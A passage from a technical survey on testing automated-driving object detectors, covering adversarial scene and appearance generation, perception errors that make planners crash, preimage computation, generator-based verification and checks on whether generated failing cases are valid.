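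Recall fell only from 93.6% to 93.2%, so SqueezeDet still found nearly all the cars. The search had targeted the detector's confidence, and mAP also falls when false alarms get higher confidence than real objects. In one example, SqueezeDet detected pedestrians where there were none.

Jain and colleagues kept the original boxes as the correct answers, even though the cars had moved. They chose small movements to make this possible, and the steady recall suggests that the old boxes still matched. With larger movements, outdated labels would cause some of the drop.

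When the researchers changed individual pixels instead of scene parameters, mAP fell to 0.05. A search over pixels has far more ways to exploit the network. A search over scene parameters finds weaker failures, but engineers can understand them because they come from changes such as turning or denting a car.

### A new appearance in the same pose

Changing only an object's appearance keeps its bounding box almost the same, so the old label stays correct as long as people still recognise the object. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) uses gradients to find appearance changes that make the detector fail. A network separates an object into a map of its parts and a code for the appearance of each part. The method then erases the object from a photograph, fills the gap and pastes in a new version with the same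 part map but different codes.

When the search could choose any codes, it often produced unrealistic objects. Shetty and colleagues therefore allowed only blends of real objects of the same class. If V_jk is the code for part k of real object j, the new code is

V_k = Σⱼ w_jk × V_jk,

where the weights w_jk are never negative and add up to 1 for each part. The gradient adjusts only these weights. A new pedestrian could have a coat between two real coats and trousers from a third person, but not a pattern unlike anything in the examples.

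YOLOv3 had an mAP of 81.2 on about 37,000 everyday photographs from its own training set. Changing the appearance of one object in each photograph lowered this to 62.4. Optimising the object's position and size as well lowered mAP to 59.5, and doing all this to two objects lowered it to 46.5. With one object, appearance alone therefore accounts for just under 19 points, and the drop exceeds 20 only when position and size are also optimised.

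The detector's confidence fell for 75% of the objects with a new appearance and for 59% of the untouched objects in the same photographs. Context partly explains this. For example, when the search turned a dog white, YOLOv3 labelled it as a sheep because there were sheep nearby. A tester should therefore check the detector's whole output after each change. Most of the failures were probably genuine, since human judges considered the label correct for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real objects.

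Driving photographs were harder to edit. Shetty and colleagues' collection has only ten classes, all quite distinct, and the search had to make drastic, unrealistic changes before the detector mistook one for another. The edited images were more realistic when the goal was only to make the detector miss the object.

### HyperNet-Adaptation

Two methods from 2026 use newer generators, and both have been tried on YOLOv8, a detector from 2023. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, HyperNet-Adaptation (HyNeA), which was developed for classifiers and detectors and can be applied to driving scenes.

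1. A version of Stable Diffusion tuned on road images draws a street from random noise, a text prompt and a label map. A ControlNet, the add-on for following layouts, guides the drawing.
2. YOLOv8 runs on the image. The test continues only if the chosen class, such as car, comes first in at least one of the five most confident detections.
3. HyNeA feeds YOLOv8's output into a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model. As in ControlNet, the original model stays frozen and the copy has no effect at first.
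4. HyNeA calculates the loss L = ‖X′ − X‖ + C, where X is the first image and X′ the current one. The first term measures the change in the pixels. C measures how far the five detections are from a wrong class that the tester has chosen.
5. The gradient of L runs back through YOLOv8 and every denoising step to the copy's weights. HyNeA adjusts these weights, draws the image again and repeats the process until YOLOv8 fails.

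HyNeA tunes the copy separately for each test, so it needs no collection of earlier failures to learn from.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with GIFTbench, an evolutionary search method that combines and alters the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. GIFTbench needs only the detector's scores. Each method generated 50 driving tests.

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Detections whose predicted class changed | 100% | 72% |
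| Detector runs per test | 5.7 | 232 |
| Time per test | 113 s | 175 s |
| Structural similarity to the first image (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Diversity across tests | 0.094 | 0.102 |

HyNeA needed about one-fortieth as many detector runs as GIFTbench but took only about a third less time. Each HyNeA run took about 20 seconds, because the gradient has to pass back through the whole image-generation process, while each GIFTbench run took less than a second. HyNeA's speed advantage would therefore shrink or disappear with a slower diffusion model or a faster competing method.

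Weissl and colleagues got the 100% by comparing YOLOv8's output on the new image with its output on the first image, not with the label map. HyNeA also leaves the scene description s unchanged and alters the generator g, so there is no d from which to calculate a new right answer. The old answer is right only if the new image still shows the car. The loss does not measure this directly, and the pixel term does little to protect small objects such as a distant pedestrian. People checked HyNeA's images only for a separate classification task with ten classes, eight of them animals, and judged that 79% still showed the original class.

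As set up here, HyNeA also looks for wrong classes, not wrong positions, so it would not find a box that is 50 centimetres off. The restriction to five detections is another problem for the braking example, because a pedestrian 40 metres away in a busy street may well not be among the top five. Weissl and colleagues introduced the restriction because averaging over thousands of detections left almost no gradient for any single one.

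### Detect

When HyNeA finds a failure, an engineer has to compare two images to guess the cause. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which is designed to change one visible feature at a time. Detect uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network in which 9,088 numbers, called channels, control the image. Many channels mainly affect one feature, such as colour or lighting.

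Detect first draws a random image and runs the network under test on it. It then estimates how sensitive the score y is to each channel c. If it has access to the network's weights, it calculates the gradient ∂y/∂c for all channels at once, and averages over ten slightly noisy copies to make the result more reliable. Otherwise it changes each channel a little and runs the network again:

sensitivity ≈ [y(c + Δ) − y(c)] / Δ.

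The channel-by-channel method takes 9,088 runs. In a trial on face images, it took 139.5 seconds, while the averaged gradients took 5.8 seconds. The channels it selected also lowered the confidence far less than those selected by the averaged gradients.

Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each of StyleGAN's coarser layers and the five most sensitive in each of its finest. It shifts them one at a time by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the images before and after each shift that had a large effect. Suppose a classifier has to recognise glasses. If a shift changes only the eyebrows and the classifier's confidence drops sharply, the classifier relies on something irrelevant. If the shift removes the glasses, the right answer has changed too. In such cases, Detect searches for the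 smallest shift that flips the prediction and asks the vision-language model for the new label. This label serves as r(s + d), which can't be calculated from StyleGAN's channels because they contain no list of objects.

Chen and colleagues left this model out of the test on cars. Their StyleGAN draws only cars, so they assumed that the label "car" stays correct whatever changes in the image. They compared this simpler version of Detect with Mimicry, which blends two StyleGAN images and adjusts the blend with an evolutionary algorithm. Across 50 random starting points, Detect averaged 3.2 seconds per test and Mimicry averaged 51 seconds. Detect's images also stayed much closer to their originals, with a structural similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.33 for Mimicry's.

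Mimicry did better at getting close to the point where YOLOv8 switches from one answer to another, with a distance of 0.26 compared with 0.64 for Detect. Chen and colleagues consider Detect less effective on cars than on faces, probably because changing a single feature is not enough to make a robust detector fail. Jain and colleagues similarly found that SqueezeDet failed only when several parameters changed together.

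Detect found single features that lowered YOLOv8's score by more than 40%, including colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint, which gives engineers something specific to investigate. But StyleGAN generates a random car, not a street with a given layout, so a tester cannot specify a car 40 metres ahead. For the pedestrian in the braking example, the same idea would be easier to apply to a scene description, where coat colour and sun height are already separate parameters.

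### Many failures or many kinds of failure

An efficient search tends to keep finding the easiest failures. If the detector is weak on dark coats at dusk, a thousand runs may produce hundreds of scenes with dark coats at dusk and never find the failure on a white van in snow.

In the DESIGNATE experiments, Attaoui and colleagues also ran the search without the similarity term, looking only for low accuracy. The median IoU fell from 0.77 to 0.67, and the median distance between the images fell from 14.97 to 12.83. By the researchers' own measure of effect size, the difference in accuracy was negligible and the difference in diversity was larger, so searching for variety as well made little difference to how low the accuracy went in this case. Random scenes were less varied than those from either search, at 10.99, so a guided search does not have to produce a narrower set of tests than random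 sampling.

The benefit depends on how the search measures variety. In another version of DESIGNATE, Attaoui and colleagues replaced the distance between features with the share of pixels that differ. That version's median feature distance was 12.67, no better than without a similarity term.

HyNeA has no term that rewards variety and relies instead on new random noise for each test. Its driving tests were slightly less diverse than GIFTbench's. This may not be a disadvantage, because GIFTbench mostly degraded its images until YOLOv8 could no longer work reliably, and degraded images can differ in many ways unrelated to traffic.

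With a scene description, a tester can enforce variety directly. After finding failures with dark coats, the tester can restrict the next search to light ones. The tester can also divide 1,200 runs into ten searches of 120, each starting from a different point of a Halton sequence. The short searches will probably find weaker failures than one long search, but they are more likely to find several different weaknesses in the detector.

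## Can one start from a wrong output and find the scenes that cause it?

HyNeA lets the tester choose a wrong class, then looks for an image that leads the detector to report it. A tester can extend this idea to a whole object list, for example one with a car missing from one frame and half a metre out of place in the next. There are too many wrong lists to try them all, so it makes sense to begin with those that would make the automated car crash. The tester can find these without images, because the planner, the software that chooses the automated car's path, receives only the list.

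### Object lists that make the car crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, edited the object list on its way to the planner. In each frame, their search can delete a vehicle, shift it or turn it. Let y be the true sequence of object lists and ŷ the edited one. The search tries to

maximise q(ŷ, y) subject to ρ(ŷ) < 0,

where q is an ordinary detection score, equal to 1 for a perfect list, and ρ is a safety margin that falls below zero when the car breaks a driving rule, for example by colliding. The result is the best-scoring list that still causes a crash. The search has three steps.

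1. It deletes one vehicle from the list for the whole drive, and repeats this for every vehicle. It keeps the vehicles whose absence causes a collision.
2. It shortens the gap by bisection. Suppose the car crashes if a vehicle is missing for all of an eight-second drive. The search then lets the gap begin at four seconds. If the car still crashes, it tries six, and if not, two. Six such steps give the latest possible start to within an eighth of a second. The search finds the earliest possible end in the same way.
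3. It puts the vehicle back for a random part of the gap, with small errors in position and direction. It keeps the change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

The third step would not work if it started from a perfect list. The planner tolerates small errors, so almost every random change would be harmless and the search would have no promising change to improve.

Sadeghi and colleagues tried this on two planners and five driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. A tracker, which links detections over time, passed the objects to the planner and dropped any vehicle that went undetected for a second. The table shows results for a score with two equally weighted parts. One is the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, direction and other properties. The other penalises the longest run of misses.

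| Driving task | Misses / correct detections after step 2 | After step 3 | Mean position error after step 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | 48 / 330 | 1 / 383 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 70 / 747 | 6 / 807 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 63 / 278 | 2 / 339 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 / 613 | 35 / 674 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
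| Following a vehicle at constant speed | 172 / 293 | 63 / 410 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |

In the left turn, a single miss and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a collision. The search avoided the penalty for long gaps, which was meant to make the score reflect what matters for planning, by replacing misses with small position errors. Some of these errors shifted a vehicle's box step by step, which misled the tracker.

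Random testing had not revealed the problem. The researchers had already adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any task. This is limited evidence of safety, since a system that crashes in 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests.

Most of the harmful lists scored higher than 99% of the lists that a real detector, BEVFusion, produced on recorded drives. The comparison is a little unfair to BEVFusion, because the search starts from a perfect list and adds only the errors needed to make it harmful, while BEVFusion makes errors throughout busy street scenes. Even so, a high score doesn't rule out a crash.

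When Sadeghi and colleagues randomly added or removed a few detections and moved some boxes in the harmful lists, the share of lists that caused a crash fell quickly, although the scores stayed high. Each harmful list is therefore similar to many harmless ones, which makes it a difficult target for a search over scenes.

### Errors that a particular detector might make

A perception error model takes the true objects in a scene and returns a list like one the detector might have produced. Sadeghi and colleagues trained such a model on BEVFusion's output and used it to estimate how likely the errors in their harmful lists were. The estimates were about as high as those for the most typical 5% of BEVFusion's real errors. But each estimate is the likelihood of one exact sequence of errors. To know how often harmful errors occur, a tester would have to add up the likelihoods of every harmful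 sequence, and Sadeghi and colleagues point out that this sum is impractical to compute.

Their model also treats each object separately and leaves out false positives. Real errors often occur together. For example, a camera-based detector may report the same car twice, at different distances along one line of sight. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) introduces an error model that processes all the objects and the road map together. For each object, it predicts the mean μ and spread σ of 32 random numbers z, which a second network, the decoder, turns into boxes. The model also has 128 spare slots for detections of objects that don't exist.

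During training, an additional network infers from the detector's actual boxes which values of z would reproduce them. The error model learns to predict similar values from the true objects alone. Hanselmann and colleagues trained one version for each of three camera-based detectors, using nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. For the detector DETR3D, the model's precision differed from the real detector's by 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the best simpler model.

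To find harmful errors, they searched over z instead of editing the boxes directly. The search tries to

maximise −d(z) + λ log p(z), with μ − κσ ≤ z ≤ μ + κσ,

where d(z) is the shortest distance between the planned path and any other object, and p(z) is the probability density of z. The first term steers the car towards a collision and the second favours common errors. The limit κ keeps each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean. Every part of the system is differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient, for at most 100 steps per attempt. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within three seconds.

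| Detector | Its real output | Most typical output of the error model | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

Hanselmann and colleagues report that the search increased the collision rate by up to 85%. That increase was for BEVFormer, whose rate rose 2.84 percentage points, from 3.36% to 6.20%. The search still found no collision in the great majority of scenes. The planner was a simple one trained to imitate human drivers, and the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. In one case, the errors made the car accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic.

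The harmful errors were no larger than DETR3D's own errors on the same recordings, which makes them much more credible than arbitrary edits. But this check compared one kind of error at a time, and a combination of errors can be very rare even when each one is common.

### From a harmful list back to a scene

Neither search produces an image. For the nuScenes scenes, a real image exists, and the detector's real output for it is usually harmless. The open question is whether some other image, with the same objects in the same places, would lead the detector to produce the harmful list. The tester can look for one by trying to

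minimise D(f(g(s)), ŷ) over s, subject to r(s) = y,

where D is again the difference between two outputs, ŷ is the chosen wrong list and y is the true one. Without the condition r(s) = y, a search for an empty list could simply remove the pedestrian from the road. With it, the search can change only what the true list leaves open, such as the coat or the light.

If the difference D only counts missing boxes, it stays at 1 until the pedestrian's box disappears, so the search has no information about which changes help. Using the detector's confidence solves this, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 already lowers D. The gradient and evolutionary methods that search for any failure can then also search for this particular one.

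A crash usually depends on a sequence of frames, so the tester has to add up D over all of them. An exact match across the whole sequence is very unlikely. In the overtaking task, the harmful sequence contains 341 misses and detections, and each detection has its own position error. A scene description may have only a few dozen free settings, and most of them, such as a car's colour, stay the same throughout the drive. An approximate match may not be enough either, because small changes often make a harmful sequence harmless.

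A more practical search targets only the feature of the output that causes the crash and leaves the rest unconstrained. After bisection, this feature is a single gap, such as "the oncoming car is missing from second 3.1 to second 3.9". The tester can search for a scene in which the detector misses the oncoming car during that time, then pass the detector's complete output to the planner to see whether the automated car still crashes.

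If the search succeeds, the tester has a scene description and images that anyone can check. If it fails, there may be no scene that causes the error, or the generator may be unable to draw one that does, such as a scene with a reflection in a wet road. The search may also have stopped at a scene that no small change makes worse for the detector, although a very different scene would have caused the error.

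A longer search can still miss a scene that causes the chosen output. If one scene in 10,000 causes the error, 10,000 random scenes have about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of missing it. A guided search usually does better, but nobody can say by how much without knowing where the failures are. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) note in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that gradient search may also fail to find an error that exists. To show that no scene causes the chosen output, a tester needs a method that covers all inputs at once.

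### Computing every input that gives an output

Methods exist for finding the inputs that cause a given output in networks built from linear steps and ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Within any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between the two, the whole network is linear, so a computer can work backwards through it exactly.

Take a toy detector with an image of just two pixels, one on a pedestrian's coat and one on the wall behind. Their brightness values, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1. The network calculates

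h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂,

and reports a pedestrian if y is at least 0.2. To find every image in which it misses the pedestrian, start from y < 0.2 and go through the four possible states of the two switches.

- Both on: x₁ would have to be larger and smaller than x₂, so there are no such images.
- Only the first on: 0 < x₁ − x₂ < 0.2.
- Only the second on: 0 < x₂ − x₁ < 0.2.
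- Both off: x₁ = x₂.

Together, these cases give every image that produces this output, without any search. They are the images in which the two values differ by less than 0.2, which make up 36% of all possible images. A coat of brightness 40 in front of a wall of brightness 120, on the usual scale up to 255, gives a difference of 0.31, and the network detects the pedestrian. In the fog from the earlier example, the brightnesses become 138 and 170, the difference falls to 0.13, and the network misses the pedestrian.

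Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe this procedure for networks with any number of layers. One of their examples shows why working backwards can be useful. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to calculate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, where the result never exceeds 20. They then asked which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105. The exact answer was −80.88 to −77.35 and 68.46 to 71.48, whereas x²/20 itself gives those values for −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. Someone testing forwards would have had little idea which inputs to try, because the training data contain no such outputs. They also proved that the network never outputs a negative number, by showing that the set of inputs for such outputs is empty.

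A network with k layers of n switches can have up to 2^(kn) cases, which is 64 for two layers of three and about 10³⁰ for two layers of 50. Forets and Schilling noticed that most cases are empty in networks with many neurons per layer, so a program can follow one case at a time and turn back when it finds that the case is empty. This finds some of the inputs, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

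Faster computers won't remove this obstacle. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026) still describes the exact calculation as infeasible in general. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Researchers therefore compute approximations. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) bounds the network's output between two linear functions. Suppose that, for x between −2 and 2, a network's output f(x) always lies between 2x − 1 and 2x + 1, and the tester wants to know where it is positive. The output must be positive when x is above 0.5 and cannot be when x is below −0.5. Between those values, the bounds don't determine whether it is positive. The range above 0.5 is an inner approximation, which contains only inputs that give the chosen output. The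 range from −0.5 upwards is an outer approximation, which contains all such inputs and perhaps some others.

For a chosen wrong output, any point in the inner approximation definitely produces that output. An empty outer approximation proves that the failure cannot happen.

If even these bounds take too long to compute, a statistical method can be used instead. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to propose regions of inputs, then draws more samples to refine them. The guarantee is then that, with high confidence, nearly all inputs in a region give the chosen output, but the few exceptions may be the ones that matter for a safety argument.

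### Putting the generator inside the proof

Even an exact set of pixel values would be of limited use for a real detector, because almost all of the images in it would look like noise. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed a way round this, which is to include the simulator in the statement to be proved:

for every s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) is true.

Here S is the set of all scenes the simulator can draw, and Φ is the requirement, for example that the detector reports every pedestrian listed in scene s. A solver, a program for solving logical and numerical formulas, either finds a scene in S that breaks the requirement or proves that there is none. To search for scenes that cause a particular wrong output ŷ, the tester writes Φ as "if the true list is y, the detector's output is not ŷ".

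Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote a tool that translates a trained network into such a formula. Their test case was a small network that must raise an alarm when a white pixel, representing an obstacle, appears in the lower half of a black-and-white image. For images of 9 by 9 pixels, of which there are 2⁸¹, the network has hidden layers of about 40 and 20 neurons. They report a successful proof in the abstract but leave the results to a later version of the paper.

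The example also avoids the main difficulty, which is writing a realistic simulator as a formula that a solver can handle. Its simulator can draw any combination of black and white pixels, so the formula for g only has to restrict each pixel to 0 or 1. A realistic simulator calculates shadows, reflections and hidden surfaces, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left open how to express these calculations in such a formula.

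Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, replaced the simulator with a small neural network, so that the solver has to deal only with networks. Their system estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Two numbers describe the scene, the distance d and the angle θ between the car and the marking. The researchers took 10,000 images from the AirSim simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white, and trained a decoder G to draw such an image from d and θ. They then asked the solver to prove that

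|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for every d and θ within a given range. They divided this range into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres wide and 0.6 degrees high, and dealt with each cell separately.

The solver works with intervals. Suppose a cell covers distances from 2.00 to 2.13 metres, and the solver shows that the estimate always lies between 1.95 and 2.20. The error is then at most 20 centimetres, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many scenes in the cell. If the solver can only narrow the estimate to between 1.80 and 2.30, an error of 30 centimetres remains possible, so it splits the cell and repeats the calculation.

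The solver proved the requirement for 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56, and reached no result for the other 126. The calculation took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. The solver found counterexamples faster than proofs, and each counterexample is a specific distance and angle that an engineer can investigate.

In a second experiment, the decoder could also draw a gap of varying width in the marking, which added a third number to the scene description. The researchers needed a different estimator and allowed an error of half a metre. The solver proved 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

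Proving a cell settles whether it contains a failure, which a failed search cannot do, but only for images that the decoder can draw. If the decoder never draws a worn marking, the proof does not cover worn markings. Cells, like evenly spread samples, become impractical with many settings. A street with a pedestrian, a few cars and some weather easily needs 20 settings, and dividing each into ten gives 10²⁰ cells.

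### How large a network can a proof cover?

The method is limited both by the need to divide the scene into cells and by the size of the networks, including the decoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the second limit with a network of 72,000 ReLUs that classifies faces in images of 128 by 128 pixels. They ran 100 checks of whether the classification stays the same as the head turns, and compared the usual approach, which includes the decoder and the whole classifier in the proof, with their own.

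Their approach leaves out the decoder and the classifier's early layers. They attach a small reversible network to the early layers' output that maps a turn of the head to a path through a latent space, where a compact set of numbers describes each image. Because this network is reversible, the solver can map the path back to the early layers' output and check only the remaining layers.

| Parts inside the proof | ReLUs or similar units | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
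|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Larger decoder and whole classifier | about 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| Largest decoder and whole classifier | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 |
| Last layers only | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

A better decoder produces more convincing images, but the solver could not complete any proofs with the largest one. Checking only the last layers took about two seconds per proof. With traffic signs, the same method proved 96 of 100 cases for ResNet18, a widely used classifier, again by checking only about 1,000 units at the end of the network.

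With this shortcut, the solver may find a failure among the intermediate values that corresponds to no image. When Hanspal and Lomuscio turned their counterexamples back into images, the classifier failed on 85% of the traffic-sign images but only 34% of the face images. A short search near each counterexample raised these shares to 92% and 100%. The method has also not yet been shown to work for detectors, which output a varying number of boxes instead of a single class.

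Verification tools can handle larger networks if the question is narrower. In 2022, an annual competition for these tools included networks with up to 140 million parameters, according to a report that Forets and Schilling reproduce in their slides. But these tools work forwards, checking whether a given region of inputs, typically one image with small changes to its pixels, can lead to a forbidden output. They don't return all the inputs that lead to a given output.

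Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the winner of that competition, α-β-CROWN, on a network that steers a car in CARLA. They trained a decoder to draw camera images from a short list of numbers, eight in one example, and joined it to the steering network. They then defined a region around the numbers for one kind of image, such as left turns, and used α-β-CROWN to check whether the network steers left for every image the decoder can draw from that region.

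This brings the approach closer to real driving, but there is no independent way to know the correct output for each point in the region. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that every point between left-turn images is also a left turn. If the decoder draws a straight road at one of these points, the proof requires the wrong behaviour there. Serrano and colleagues avoid this problem because distance and angle are inputs to their decoder, so r(s) is known for every point, provided the decoder draws what its inputs describe.

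Search is therefore the practical choice for a complete detector with a realistic generator. Proofs are more useful for small parts of the system, such as a network that estimates one distance, or for a few scene settings in a narrow range.

### From an output to the possible truths

A tester may also want to know how far from the truth a given output is likely to be. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to answer this. An inverse perception contract takes the perceived value ŷ and the vehicle's own state x, such as its speed and position, and returns a set A(x, ŷ) that should contain the true value y. The contract's error is the probability that it doesn't:

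Pr(y ∉ A(x, ŷ)).

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and the contract returns a range of 39 to 43 metres. The range isn't centred on 40 because this detector tends to place pedestrians too close. In three dimensions, Sun and colleagues use an ellipsoid instead of a range. Training penalises the network when the true position lies outside the ellipsoid and when the ellipsoid is large. Without the second penalty, the network could avoid the first by always returning an ellipsoid big enough to contain every possible position.

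They tested the idea on a small quadcopter that used its camera to find a landing pad. Standard software, not a trained detector, calculated the pad's position from a printed marker on it. The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. After training on 5,000 measurements, the contract missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. If the ellipsoid was too large for a safe landing, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every measurement as correct failed in nine.

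Sun and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the contract's error. It is the average training loss plus a small margin and the term

(12L/α) × √(p/N),

where p is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of measurements, L describes how sharply the result reacts to a change in the parameters, and α is a training setting. The network has about 10,900 parameters, so the square root is about 1.5. Unless L/α is below about 0.06, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The test flights are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

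These results are evidence only for similar conditions. When the researchers increased the camera's delay in four steps without retraining the contract, its error rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. A contract trained on dry roads could become just as unreliable in the rain.

A contract works backwards from an output to a set of true positions, not to a scene. It doesn't show whether a dark coat or a low sun caused the error, and it provides no image to run through the detector again. It also needs a perceived value to start from, so it doesn't work for a pedestrian the detector missed completely.

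The contract can still help a tester choose a target for the inverse search. If a planner crashes only when the detector places a car three metres from its true position, and the contract's sets are never more than one metre wide, that error is probably rare in the conditions covered by the contract's training data. The tester can try errors inside the sets first, then look for the three-metre error in conditions that the training data did not include.

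## Is the failing case a valid test?

If the generator leaves out a pedestrian, the test wrongly counts a miss by the detector, and these false misses can easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose the generator leaves the pedestrian out of 5% of images, and the detector misses 2% of the pedestrians who do appear. In 1,000 images, the generator omits 50 pedestrians and the detector misses 19 of the other 950. The test counts 69 failing cases, but the generator caused 72% of them.

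A guided search can raise this share because it keeps whatever lowers the detector's confidence, and a missing pedestrian lowers it a lot. In the traffic-light test by Mozumder and colleagues, the generator caused every failure they inspected.

### Sorting the causes

A failing case is a valid test if the image shows what the label describes and the vehicle could meet such a scene within its operational design domain. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

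1. Check the scene description. If two objects overlap, or if the road, speed, light or weather lies outside the operational design domain, reject the case. This needs no image.
2. Check the right answer. If a truck hides the pedestrian completely and no detector could be expected to report them, correct the rule r.
3. Compare the image with the scene description. If nobody is standing where the pedestrian should be, the generator made the mistake. If the pedestrian is in the wrong place, move the label and score the detector again.
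4. Find out whether the failure depends on the generator. Draw the scene with a different generator, or find real images of similar scenes, and run the detector on those. If it fails on them too, accept the case. Otherwise, mark it as unconfirmed.

The table applies these checks to six failing cases with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

| What the tester finds | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
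| The pedestrian's legs pass through a parked car | 1 | Invalid, because the scene is impossible |
| It is night, and the braking system is only for use in daylight | 1 | Invalid, because the scene is outside the operational design domain |
| The image shows an empty road | 3 | Invalid, because the detector was right to return nothing |
| The pedestrian is 60 cm too far to the left, and the detector's box fits the figure in the image | 3 | Wrong label; the detector passes after correction |
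| The pedestrian is plainly visible, but the detector finds them in a graphics engine's version of the scene | 4 | Unconfirmed |
| The detector also misses the pedestrian in the graphics engine's version and in similar real images | 4 | Valid |

The misplaced pedestrian is easy to overlook because the image looks fine and the offset is only just over SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit. The image of the empty road can still be used, with a corrected label, as a false-positive test, which the detector has passed.

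### People as judges

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is an invalid test for a network that classifies animals, even though the network will still label it as an animal. They distinguish validity from realism, so a digitally altered image of a dog can look odd and still be valid if it is clearly a dog.

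For a pedestrian detector, this definition isn't quite enough. An image of an empty road is a valid input even if its label wrongly says that a pedestrian is present. The tester needs to know whether people can interpret the image and whether they see what the label describes. Riccio and Tonella tested five generators of test images for classifiers on three tasks, with 220 people as judges. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but the generators did not always preserve the expected label. These generators rely on small changes to an image leaving its label correct. When a change makes the label wrong, the classifier can appear to have made an error.

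A judge who is told "there should be a pedestrian here" may see one in a dark smudge, so it is safer to hide the label and ask the judge to mark every pedestrian in the image. The set should also include real photographs and images on which the detector succeeded, so that the judge can't assume that every image contains a pedestrian who is hard to see. An enlarged view is best for deciding whether the generator drew the pedestrian at all, but the judge should see the image at its normal size to decide whether a person could reasonably notice the pedestrian.

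### A second network as judge

People are too slow to check thousands of failing cases, so testers often use another network. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) used three detectors to measure how often a generator draws small objects wrongly. The layouts came from 500 real aerial photographs containing 4,459 objects, such as vehicles, ships and people. Most were between 8 and 22 pixels across. A generator drew a new image from each layout.

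The detectors also miss some objects in real photographs. To allow for this, Jeong and colleagues calculated

shortfall = (R − G) / R,

where R is the share of real objects that the detectors find and G is the share of generated ones. If they find 90% of real vehicles but only 60% of generated ones, the shortfall is 0.33.

With default settings, the generator had an overall shortfall of 0.36 for object presence. On similar scales, it scored 0.33 for wrong classes, 0.20 for wrong sizes and 0.17 for wrong positions. The detectors also reported 10.1 objects per image outside the layout, compared with 4.7 in real photographs. The generator therefore probably added unrequested objects, and a tester could mistake detections of them for false positives.

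Jeong and colleagues reduced these errors by giving the objects more weight in training and increasing the layout's influence during image generation. The shortfall for presence fell to 0.15 and the score for wrong classes to 0.08. A common measure of how well an image fits its text prompt barely changed, so a whole-image score is a poor guide to small objects.

These figures come from one generator and mostly from views from directly above, so they don't give an error rate for street scenes. SMIRK's pedestrian, at 14 by 40 pixels, is slightly larger than most objects in the benchmark. Jeong and colleagues haven't compared their scores with human judgements. The three detectors ranked the versions of the generator in the same order, but their scores for the default version ranged from 62 to 73 out of 100.

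Using a second detector to check whether a failing case is valid is circular if both detectors have the same weaknesses. Comparing results with those on real photographs corrects for the second detector's average error rate, but it can't show whether an individual case is valid. If the second detector finds a pedestrian where the scene description puts one, the generator very probably drew the pedestrian, and the first detector's miss is probably a real failure. If the second detector finds nothing, either the pedestrian is absent or both detectors missed them.

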